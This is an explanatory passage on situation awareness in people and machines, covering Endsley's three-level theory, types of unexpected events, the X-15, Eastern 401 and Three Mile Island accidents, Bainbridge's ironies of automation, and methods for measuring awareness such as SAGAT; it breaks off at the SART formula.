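# Situation awareness in people and machines, and how each copes with the unexpected

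## What situation awareness is and what makes an event unexpected

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them), gave it its standard definition in 1988. Her theory has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant things in a changing situation, Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and Level 3 is projection of what comes next. If a ball rolls into the road ahead of a car, for example, the driver sees the ball (Level 1), infers that a child has been playing nearby (Level 2) and expects the child to run out after it (Level 3). The driver therefore brakes before any child is in view.

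A person's goal determines which things are relevant. A driver can ignore the house numbers that a courier on the same street is reading. Awareness can also stop at any level. A learner may see the ball as clearly as a driver with thirty years' experience but not understand what it means. Good awareness does not guarantee a good outcome either, since a driver can anticipate the child and still hit the wrong pedal. Researchers argued for three decades about how the mind gets from one level to the next and how to measure it.

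The idea developed among military pilots and spread to air traffic control, power plants and operating theatres. Engineers then applied it to machines. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, includes autonomous systems among the things engineers now design around it. A self-driving car has to do some version of the driver's job with the ball. Its sensors detect the object, and its software classifies it and forecasts where it will go and what may follow it.

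AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of itself and of whether someone is testing it, as in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and the experiments in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). Here the term has its older sense, a grasp of the surrounding situation.

### Unexpected for whom?

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Sweden's radiation safety authority commissioned a review of how people cope with events they haven't planned for. The review, *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), defines the unexpected as a mismatch between what people perceive and what they expected that they cannot immediately manage by understanding it or acting on it. The second half of the definition excludes most everyday surprises, such as a phone call or a colleague arriving late,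 because people can manage them immediately.

An event that fails to happen can be unexpected too. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes missing events in its definition. It also distinguishes expectedness from severity and frequency, which people tend to confuse with one another. A crew that has watched an engine's oil pressure fall for ten minutes may fully expect the emergency that follows, while a routine instruction from the control tower can surprise the same crew.

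Whether an event is unexpected therefore depends on the person or machine that encounters it. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a simulated world for testing AI agents, gives the example of a room whose layout is flipped. This is a new situation for an agent built to navigate by a fixed layout, but an agent that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances by laser, may carry on as before.

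### Four kinds of unexpected event

Which responses can work depends largely on what the person or designer lacked beforehand, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of unexpected event: a rare event that somebody foresaw, a gradual change in conditions, a known thing in a new combination, and something for which the person or designer had no category.

Engine failure on an airliner is the standard example of a rare event. Pilots seldom experience one, but they rehearse it in simulators and carry a checklist for it. After a first engine shutdown in twenty years of flying, one pilot reported that it felt like the thousandth. Because only the timing is unknown, trainers and designers can work out the response in advance, and the crew has to recognise the event and retrieve that response. The sociologist Ron Westrum, whose typology Paries and Somvang summarise, calls such events regular threats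 and holds that a standard response is enough.

The engine shutdown comes from Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and abnormal situations*, who reviewed 107 reports that pilots filed with a voluntary US safety scheme between January 1999 and July 2000. They classed 22 of the emergencies as "textbook", and crews had problems with only three of those. Crews handled 25 of the 107 situations well, including about six of the 85 that were not textbook. Paries and Somvang quote the corresponding success rates, 86% and 7%, from a later NASA report, and conclude that lack of anticipation disrupts people far more than the severity of the threat does.

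That is probably right, but the figures alone don't establish it. Pilots chose what to report, nobody verified their accounts, and crews whose emergencies went badly may have had more reason to report them. Textbook emergencies also generally involved a single malfunction, so they were simpler as well as better rehearsed, and the count can't separate the effects of simplicity and rehearsal.

A gradual change can end in a sudden surprise because no single moment prompts anyone to reach for a checklist. Hancock and colleagues cite an aircraft on autopilot at high altitude, without enough thrust to maintain both its altitude and its speed. The autopilot maintains altitude while the speed falls. Each reading is much like the one before, so a distracted pilot does not notice the problem until the wings stall.

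Rehearsing the stall helps only at the end of that sequence. To catch the drift earlier, someone has to compare the present with a baseline from well before, or set a limit in advance and act when the reading crosses it. People are bad at watching for faint, infrequent signals, and Hancock and colleagues would rather redesign the task than train pilots to watch more closely. They recommend flight-deck displays that show how a system's behaviour is changing over time. One measure they favour is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, because readings can become more variable before a failure while their average still looks normal. No trial has tested this recommendation on the flight deck.

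When familiar conditions occur in a new combination, recognizing one of them can lead people to the wrong response. In one of Burian and Barshi's reports, a crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing out to the runway and tried to use the hydraulic failure checklist. Hydraulic failures and taxiing were both familiar, but the checklist had been designed for use in flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another pilot noticed that the Boeing 757 checklist for smoke on the ground had crews switch off a fan, a step that was harmless in the air but on the ground removed the main cooling for the aircraft's equipment.

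No one can write a checklist for every combination of faults. A machine with twenty parts, each either working or broken, has 2²⁰ possible states, more than a million, and an airliner has far more than twenty parts. For this reason, Hancock and colleagues expect "if-then" checklists to become an insufficient safety strategy as aircraft grow more automated. When no checklist fits, it is useful to ask what a procedure assumes about the rest of the situation, and then to reason from how the parts work. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a related distinction for AI agents, between changes to a single object, such as its mass, and changes in how objects relate to one another. A key that no longer opens its usual door would belong to the second group, even though the key and the door look the same as before.

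Some events fit no category that anyone had beforehand. Paries's examples are mad cow disease and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody could have put such an event on a watch list, so better monitoring would not have helped. The people involved must first notice that none of their explanations fits, which is difficult because they keep looking for evidence that the familiar one does. They then need time to work out what is happening. Meanwhile, any action that is tolerably safe under most explanations is worth taking, such as slowing down, stopping or keeping people away.

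Paries and Somvang report evidence that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unanticipated one may destabilise them. In an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, Shawn Pruchnicki of Ohio State University uses "robustness" for the trained response and "resilience" for the ability to carry on where no checklist exists. An airline needs both, but training for one takes simulator time away from the other.

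Real events can fit more than one of these categories. Everyone at Fukushima knew what a tsunami was, but the wave was higher than the plant's designers had assumed. September 11 was arguably a new combination, since hijackings and suicide attacks both had long histories. The classification depends on what responders had in mind at the time, and hindsight makes almost anything look foreseeable.

### How machines come to act as they do

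A checklist is close to a computer program that people carry out. In a hand-programmed system, engineers write down what the machine should do in each case they anticipate. An emergency-braking program, for example, might apply full brakes when the radar detects an object ahead and the time to impact falls below 1.5 seconds. The computer follows that rule exactly, even in circumstances the engineers never considered. Anyone who can read the code can find the 1.5-second threshold and question whether it is right.

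A learned system gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers gather many street images, and people mark the pedestrians in them to produce the training data. The system is a very long formula with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, which start out random, so its first answers are useless. A training program feeds in an image, compares the formula's answer with the human label, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It goes through the whole collection many times, until the errors are acceptably few. Engineers then usually freeze the numbers and put the system into use. Nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and it is hard to find one by inspecting the numbers.

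Labels are only one source of correction. A game-playing agent can learn from its score, and a language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These are learned in this broad sense. Many products combine learned and hand-written parts, such as a learned pedestrian detector that feeds a hand-written braking rule.

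Both kinds of system are built on their designers' assumptions about the world. The braking program's assumptions are in its list of cases and its threshold, since 1.5 seconds may be plenty on dry asphalt and far too little on ice. The learned detector's assumptions are in the choice of what to photograph, which labels to offer and which errors to count as serious. If all the images come from sunny streets, training has not adjusted the detector for snow. If the only labels are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", a horse and cart must get one of those labels or none. These choices all rest on the assumption that conditions in use will resemble the training data. When they do not, engineers call the mismatch distribution shift.

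Board games make such assumptions easy to see because designers can break them one at a time. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, set out to build AI that copes with novelty, which it defined as whatever violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) applies this definition to Monopoly. Changing the blue Boardwalk property to lime green, a colour found nowhere else on the board, alters an attribute of a known object. Adding a new type of building beside the houses and hotels introduces a class of object that is new to the agent. A human player would ignore the colour and ask for the rules of the new building. The colour causes trouble for software only if the software identifies properties by colour. A hand-written player with code for only houses and hotels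 has no instructions for the new building, and a learned player whose inputs record only houses and hotels cannot detect it.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose grading how much artificial systems of every sort can register and respond to. They take Endsley's concept of situation awareness as a precedent and make no claim about consciousness. They suggest five provisional dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the machine's own physical state, of its own processing, and of the actions open to it. A system earns credit for abilities that hold up across varied conditions. A thermostat does not qualify, because it reacts to temperature but cannot adapt that reaction or combine it with other information. Meertens and colleagues leave the tasks and scoring to whoever applies the proposal. They point to one experiment, with a swarm of warehouse robots, that varied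 how precisely the robots knew where boxes were and whether they could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The robots with the most detailed information on both counts were not the most efficient.

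## Early automation and the accidents that exposed its limits, 1967 to 1983

Engineers and accident investigators encountered the loss of situation awareness well before Endsley defined the term. In three accidents between 1967 and 1979, trained operators held a false belief about their machine for minutes or hours, despite available evidence against it. In the earliest accident, the machine adjusted itself during flight, and its adjustments also went wrong.

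### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to 45,000 feet and released it. On its highest flights it climbed out of the usable atmosphere, then glided back to land in the California desert. The air pressure on its tail ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot, so a tail movement that did nothing at the top of the climb could throw the aircraft about on the way down.

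In two of the three X-15s, the pilot chose the control settings by hand. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. The crucial setting was the gain, the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. At a gain of 0.5, an unwanted roll of 10 degrees per second produces 5 degrees of tail movement. The aircraft wobbles if the gain is too low, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and the next overshoots the other way.

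The MH-96 found a value between these extremes without measuring speed or air density. It raised the gain until the tail began to tremble on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the tremble below a preset limit. In thin air the tail had little effect, so the gain could climb to its maximum. In thicker air the tremble should have started sooner and brought the gain down.

The gain was in effect an estimate of how strongly the tail was affecting the aircraft's motion. It often worked well. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way across most of its flight conditions, the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand, and pilots preferred the system to fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. But electrical noise or a pilot's frequent control movements could drive the gain too low, and slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the tremble and leave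 the gain too high during re-entry.

The most dangerous error came from large, slow signals that saturated the electronics and masked the tremble. The gain then rose past its safe value, and the tail began to swing. The swing grew until the actuators reached full speed, and then it sustained itself. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights the pitch corrections used up all their available movement, so the pilot briefly had no roll control.

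The MH-96 also removed cues that pilots were used to. For instance, it cancelled the change in the aircraft's balance that normally follows when the landing gear comes down, and some pilots missed having that confirmation that the gear was down. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that on a 1962 flight, Neil Armstrong pushed the stick to lower the nose while one of the system's automatic modes opposed him, and he strayed far from his planned course.

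On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams made his seventh X-15 flight, in the aircraft with the MH-96. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of the experiment before it was installed. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. He then switched his main attitude indicator to a second, rarely used mode meant for precise pointing, and rocked the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon.

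The rocking went two or three times further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams* recounts that the nose was 15 degrees off course at the top of the climb, 266,000 feet. The drift paused and then resumed, and within 30 seconds the aircraft was descending at right angles to its flight path. Barshi and his colleagues find that Adams's control movements fitted the indicator's ordinary mode, although he had left it in the other one, so he may have been responding sensibly to a reading he had misinterpreted.

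The control room had no display of heading, but the flight controller told Adams that he was "right on the heading", and later that he was in "real good shape". Thirty-six seconds after the second reassurance, Adams radioed that he was in a spin. Some of the ground staff did not believe him, and nobody had a recommended technique for recovering an X-15 from a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at more than four times the speed of sound. Adams had earlier been wrong about where the nose was pointing, but he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the tail at its maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The controller's gain needed to fall as the air quickly thickened, but the oscillation kept it too high. Forces on the aircraft passed 15 times gravity, and it broke up 17 seconds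 after the oscillation began.

The accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. It was puzzled that Adams had missed so large an error, since it believed the cockpit instruments were working accurately. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the equipment and the control room. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the boost or the experiments. Ground staff had erratic data from the aircraft, as well as height and speed figures that disagreed with radar, and one of them had reported abnormal control movements. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground had aborted it then. Adams also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. Disengaging it would probably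 have prevented the final oscillation.

No one can establish what Adams thought the indicator meant. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the electrical, control and instrument failures substantially affected his decisions, which makes it hard to separate his error from the machine's failures. The need for a heading display on the ground is clearer, and NASA installed one after the crash. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) write in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that the crash was still the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

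### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Flight 401 was approaching Miami with 176 people aboard. The plane was a Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body jet, and had been in service for four months. The green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down failed to come on. The captain broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and told the first officer to engage the autopilot while they dealt with the problem.

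The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes what followed. The first officer removed the light's cover and jammed it while putting it back, and the captain tried to help. The flight engineer went below to look at the wheel through an optical sight but could see nothing in the dark. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to assist him.

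A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control column, depending on which of two autopilots was in use, would release the autopilot's altitude hold. The autopilot would then hold the angle of the nose but not the altitude. Its lever stayed in place, and the only signs of the change were a small light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the panel. The flight recorder shows a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, as the captain was speaking to the flight engineer. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the column as he turned. Someone later eased back the throttles, probably to bring the speed down, and the aircraft began to sink.

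At 1,750 feet a half-second chime sounded, but nobody on the voice recording mentions it. An amber light should have flashed as well, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not operate below 2,500 feet, according to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*. About a minute later an air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar. Such readings were sometimes wrong for a sweep or two, so he asked only how things were coming along. The crew replied that they would like to turn back towards the airport.

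The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed the descent throughout, but the crew believed the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later of their injuries. The nose wheel had been locked down all along, and both bulbs in its indicator had burned out.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. Other findings in its report help explain that failure. The captain had 29,700 flying hours, but only 280 of them in the L-1011. Eastern did not let its pilots fly in the mode that the autopilot had slipped into, so they had little chance to learn how light a touch would change the aircraft's path. Pilots also testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers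 had anticipated. The FAA counts the crash among those that led airlines to adopt crew resource management, which trains crews to divide work and speak up so that somebody is always flying the aircraft.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. Pressure in the circuit rose, a relief valve opened as designed to release it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it.

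A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that this belief led them to disregard other indications. The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

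The leak lasted about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until operators closed another valve downstream. Several signs had pointed to a leak, according to the news outlet BTW Media: the drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, the building's sump was filling and pressure in the cooling circuit was falling. The operators did not know that the reactor was losing coolant, and they cut back the emergency cooling.

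Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but overlooked two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the flow. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, but nobody knows why he missed the other. No one opened the valves for eight minutes.

Other investigations had blamed "operator error", because the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission agreed about the cooling but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The operators had received no specific training in the dangers of saturation, the point at which the coolant boils and starts turning to steam. With the mental model they had (the understanding a person uses to interpret and predict a system's behaviour), they had little reason to connect the signs with a leak.

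In Endsley's later terms, the crew at Miami failed mainly at Level 1, because they did not look at instruments that were correct. The operators at Three Mile Island saw the valve light but misunderstood it, which is a Level 2 failure. A sensor on the valve itself would have addressed the problem at Three Mile Island, but another gauge would have added little at Miami, where the altitude was already displayed.

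### Bainbridge's ironies

Four years after Three Mile Island, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such trouble might grow as automation improved. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can. But designers also make mistakes, which become a source of operating problems. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones.

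The operator usually still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do some of this watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a given decision is right.

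Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Operators become less adept at handling the controls and slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. An operator who has only been watching a plant must also work out what it is doing after the alarm sounds, whereas one who has been controlling it already knows. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they face the task at its most difficult with little recent practice. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Researchers later called this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

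She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies for working out what is wrong. She thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

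Bainbridge also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large for the controller to correct, which leaves the operator little time to act. Computers could help by giving advice, catching errors, adapting displays to the task at hand and taking over some work from an overloaded operator. If the operator has to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow. The plant needs an automatic shutdown for events that move too fast for anyone to follow. She suggested that the most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

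Her paper reported no new experiment, and the three accidents support only part of it. Flight 401's crew were distracted for about four minutes, far too short for attention to fade through boredom, and none of the three accidents was clearly caused by a decayed skill. The accidents do show people trusting an automatic function or an indicator without checking it against other evidence. Direct tests of how well people monitor automation came later.

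*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own field. It contends that specialists use training, procedures, design and automation to limit variation in how people work, although few of those measures would succeed if people did not adapt their work to the circumstances.

### Where pilots' term came from

Military pilots already had a term, "situation awareness", for what these crews had lost. Histories usually credit the phrase to US Air Force crews returning from Korea and Vietnam, though many of these accounts were written decades later. They often begin the history of the idea with Oswald Boelcke, a German fighter pilot of the First World War who stressed becoming aware of the enemy before the enemy became aware of you.

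The crews used the term "situation awareness" for the ability that decided air combat, which was to see what an opponent was doing and anticipate the next move a fraction of a second before the opponent could do the same. Air Force pilots also associated it with observing and orienting, the first two steps of the decision cycle that the fighter pilot John Boyd taught, which were followed by deciding and acting. As automation spread through civil cockpits during the 1980s, human factors researchers began applying the term to crews who had lost track of their own aircraft.

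## The three-level theory, its tests and its critics, 1988 to 2021

By the early 1990s aviation researchers used the term "situation awareness" constantly and defined it in at least half a dozen ways. Some called it a skill, others a kind of knowledge, and one a "sixth sense". Many of them met in Orlando in February 1993. *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), the proceedings edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, records that they agreed the idea mattered but not on how to measure it. Endsley's definition outlasted most of the others, probably because she paired it with an account of how the mind works and a test that produced numbers. She presented both in Orlando and published the fullest versions in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995.

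### How the mind gets from one level to the next

The theory starts from two limits. People can attend to only a few things at once, so becoming more aware of one thing often means becoming less aware of another. They also have a small working memory, which they use to hold and manipulate information from moment to moment. A beginner has to use it for nearly everything: combining a new reading with earlier ones, working out what it means, forecasting what will happen and choosing a response. Forecasting is especially demanding because the person has to keep in mind the present, the likely future, the rules for predicting one from the other and the actions that would suit that future. A trainee air traffic controller can manage this for two aircraft, but twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, any of which might conflict.

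Experienced people get round the limit by using schemas, which are general patterns stored in long-term memory. A controller's schema for a landing queue has places for the number of aircraft, their order and their spacing, and the controller fills in the details of today's queue. For Endsley, a mental model is a schema of how a particular system behaves, such as how different types of aircraft climb, turn and slow down. Situation awareness is the current state of that model, for example that one aircraft is descending through 9,000 feet and another is about to cross its path.

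To explain how such a model makes predictions, Endsley borrowed from a 1986 account of learning by the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues. The model does two jobs. One, written P, sorts real things into categories and discards most of the detail. The other, written T′, predicts how the categories will change. If x is the state of the world now and M(x) is what it really becomes a minute later, then a good model satisfies

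T′(P(x)) ≈ P(M(x)).

The left side means "classify the situation, then predict", and the right side means "wait, then classify what happened". Suppose a controller classifies two aircraft as "same height, converging" and predicts a conflict. If the aircraft pass well apart, either the category was too coarse or the prediction rule was wrong, and the controller can refine one or the other. Years of such corrections produce finer categories and better rules.

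An expert can match the present scene to a stored pattern almost instantly, which leaves working memory free. Some patterns come with a script, a ready-made sequence of actions, so the expert may barely have to choose what to do. Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders suggest the same. The match need not be exact, because the expert's mental model supplies default values for whatever the expert has not checked. For example, a controller assumes that an airliner is flying at a normal airliner's speed unless something suggests otherwise. Defaults make experts fast, but they can also make them confident when they are wrong. The Flight 401 crew's belief that the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet looks like a default that nobody had reason to question until it was too late.

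When no stored pattern fits the situation, an expert has to reason step by step in working memory, as a beginner does. The theory's main implication for unexpected events is that experience should help much less with an event that fits none of a person's categories than with a rare event they have rehearsed.

Goals determine which model a person uses, and the model then directs attention to the readings that matter. A striking event can also change a person's goals, as when an alarm makes a pilot abandon one goal for another. So the three levels are not a strict sequence. Someone who understands a situation well (Level 2) may look for a particular reading (Level 1) because of what they expect to happen (Level 3). The set of relevant things also grows and shrinks with the task. A fighter pilot may be concerned with aircraft a hundred miles away at one moment and only the nearest one at the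 next.

Awareness takes time to build, since one glance at an altimeter shows a plane's height but not how fast it is descending. People also vary in how confident they are in their awareness, and their confidence may not match its accuracy. A pilot may be right about an enemy's position but too unsure to act on it, or may be certain of a position that is wrong. Acting also changes the situation, so the person then has to perceive the new one.

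Endsley kept awareness separate from decisions and performance. An air traffic controller can miss a conflict between aircraft and still avoid an accident by luck. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe the link as probabilistic, meaning that good awareness raises the chance of good performance. The separation matters for testing the theory because, if researchers could detect awareness only through performance, they could not find out whether one affects the other.

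### Where awareness breaks down

Endsley sorted failures of awareness by the level at which they occur. At Level 1, the information may be missing, hard to detect, available but not observed, misread, or noticed and then forgotten. At Level 2, the person may have no adequate mental model, use the wrong one, or rely too much on default values. At Level 3, the mental model may not be detailed enough to forecast with, or the person may project a current trend too far into the future.

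In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley applied this scheme to incident reports from the same voluntary US safety programme that Burian and Barshi later used. Of the awareness errors they identified, 76% were at Level 1, 20% at Level 2 and 3% at Level 3. The most common type, about 35% of the total, was failing to observe available information.

Roughly a quarter of all the errors involved information that was missing or hard to detect, so the 76% is not simply a measure of inattention. Telling a crew to look harder does not help if the cockpit does not display the reading they need.

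In medicine, errors are spread differently across the three levels. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) examined anonymous reports that German hospital staff had filed between April and November 2013. Two experts read each report, identified the critical action or omission, and judged whether poor awareness had caused it. They found an awareness error in 163 of the 200 cases, or 81.5%. Perception failed in 38.0% of the cases, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12.0%.

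Those percentages are shares of all 200 cases, whereas Jones and Endsley's are shares of the awareness errors only. Calculated their way, the hospital figures become about 47%, 39% and 15%. Perception errors are still the most common, but comprehension errors make up about twice the share they did in aviation.

Some of the perception errors in the hospital reports came from the equipment or the building. An emergency doctor did not hear a pager over the noise of an intensive care unit. Staff moved a patient between rooms without a monitor because fetching one took time, and the first blood pressure reading after the move was dangerously low. A pump programmed for one anaesthetic contained a different one. The pump's display named the drug in small type, and nobody noticed for hours that the syringe was emptying far too slowly.

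In one comprehension error, an anaesthetist connected a syringe that he thought contained a painkiller, because a nurse had told him it was prepared and the drug's label lay beside it. It held only the diluting solution, and the nurse had expected him to add the drug. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and deepening the anaesthesia did not help. Schulz and his colleagues classed this as over-reliance on default values, although they noted that the unopened drug was lying on the table and that unclear communication contributed. The case could almost as easily count as a failure of perception.

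The raters had the same difficulty. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an awareness error, but in only 67% on its level. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second. Their coding rule also favoured Level 1, because they recorded only the lowest level when linked errors occurred at several. The X-15 crash shows why the level can be hard to determine, since errors at different levels would have left the same wreckage. Michael Adams made a Level 1 error of memory if he forgot that he had changed his indicator's mode, but a Level 2 error if he knew and interpreted the needle by the wrong rule.

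A bigger weakness is that neither study had a comparison group. Nobody coded a matching set of uneventful flights or operations, so we cannot tell from the figures how much more common awareness errors are when things go wrong. Raters who already know that a patient came to harm may also find it easy to see what the staff ought to have noticed. The percentages can help designers decide where to look for trouble, but they are poor evidence that lost awareness caused four-fifths of the incidents.

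### SAGAT: freeze, ask and score

Measuring awareness before an outcome avoids part of that problem, but several obvious methods don't work well. Eye-tracking records where a person looked but not what they understood. Overall performance also depends on skill, tactics and luck. An experimenter could delete an aircraft from a radar screen and time the operator's reaction, but an operator who notices may say nothing, assuming the aircraft will reappear on the next sweep.

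Measuring awareness of only one item can also mislead. In an early study, Endsley found that a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of altitude but worsened their awareness of distance and bearing. Researchers who tested only altitude would have judged the display a success.

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, to measure situation awareness. Researchers first interview experts about the goals of the job, the decisions it involves and the information each decision needs, then use the results to write questions at all three levels. During a simulation, they stop the action at a random moment and blank every display. The operator answers all the questions or a random selection, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record. Because operators can't predict the moment or the questions, they gain little by watching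 one instrument for the sake of the test.

Here is an invented freeze for an air traffic controller handling four flights, A to D. The researchers have decided in advance to accept altitude answers within 500 feet of the true value.

| Question | Level | Answer | Simulator's record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is A's altitude? | 1 | 24,000 feet | 23,600 feet | 1 |
| Which flight entered the sector last? | 1 | B | C | 0 |
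| Which flight is off its assigned course? | 2 | D | D | 1 |
| Are A and D far enough apart now? | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Which pair will come too close within five minutes? | 3 | A and C | B and C | 0 |
| Which flight will leave the sector next? | 3 | A | A | 1 |

The controller scores four out of six: one of two at Level 1, two of two at Level 2 and one of two at Level 3. One freeze gives too little data to judge by, so suppose the researchers run ten with an old display and ten with a new one, which gives 20 answers per level for each display. With the old display the controller gets 18, 12 and 9 right at the three levels, or 39 out of 60. With the new one the scores are 15, 14 and 16, or 45 out of 60. The total rises from 65% to 75% and projection from 45% to 80%, but perception falls from 90% to 75%, which the total alone would not show. Whether the new display is better overall depends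 on what the controller can look up when needed.

One worry about SAGAT is that it tests memory. Endsley checked this with twelve former military fighter pilots, who had flown an average of 3,310 hours. In two teams of six, they fought fifteen simulated battles, each of which froze once at a random point. Each pilot then answered 26 questions in a random order, which gave about 90 answers to each question at different delays after the freeze. If the answers had depended on working memory, errors should have risen sharply after 30 to 60 seconds. Endsley concluded that errors did not rise this way. A second experiment found that the freezes did not change how the pilots behaved in the simulator.

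These results support SAGAT for people like those pilots. Each had done 18 practice trials with the questions and knew that a freeze might come at any time. Endsley acknowledged that this could help them store and recall the answers. A trainee with weaker schemata might forget faster. A study this small could also miss a modest effect of delay or interruption.

Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist who spoke at Orlando, had a different doubt. Scoring assumes that the experimenter's description of the situation is the right one. Even altitude depends on whether you measure from the ground or from sea level, and a controller may organise the traffic in a useful way that the questions do not cover. Careful interviews with experts reduce this problem but cannot rule out that a low score reflects a mismatch between two reasonable descriptions.

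### SPAM and SART

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. Frank Durso and colleagues introduced it in the mid-1990s, in a study of chess players. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when the workload allows, then hears the question and answers. Researchers measure the time from the question to a correct answer and treat a shorter time as better awareness. They can use the delay before acceptance as a separate measure of workload.

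One controller might accept a question after four seconds and correctly name the next flight to leave the sector two seconds after hearing it. Another might accept just as quickly but take nine seconds to answer because she has to search the screen. SAGAT might mark both right or both wrong. SPAM credits operators for knowing where to look, which is sensible, since people at work do not memorise everything on a display. But operators answer when they have time, so the method can miss the overloaded moments that matter most. The questions may also draw operators' attention to something they had neglected.

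Testing operators' awareness takes preparation, and asking them to rate it themselves takes a few minutes. Taylor and Selcon, at the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, described the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, in the collection that Gilson and colleagues edited. Taylor had interviewed aircrew about times when their awareness was good or poor, and derived ten factors from what they described. Three concern the demands of the situation: its instability, complexity and variability. Four concern the supply of attention: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The last three, the quantity and quality of information and familiarity with the situation, concern understanding. After a task the operator rates each factor, or just the three groups, usually from 1 to 7. The researchers then calculate

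SA = U − (D − S),

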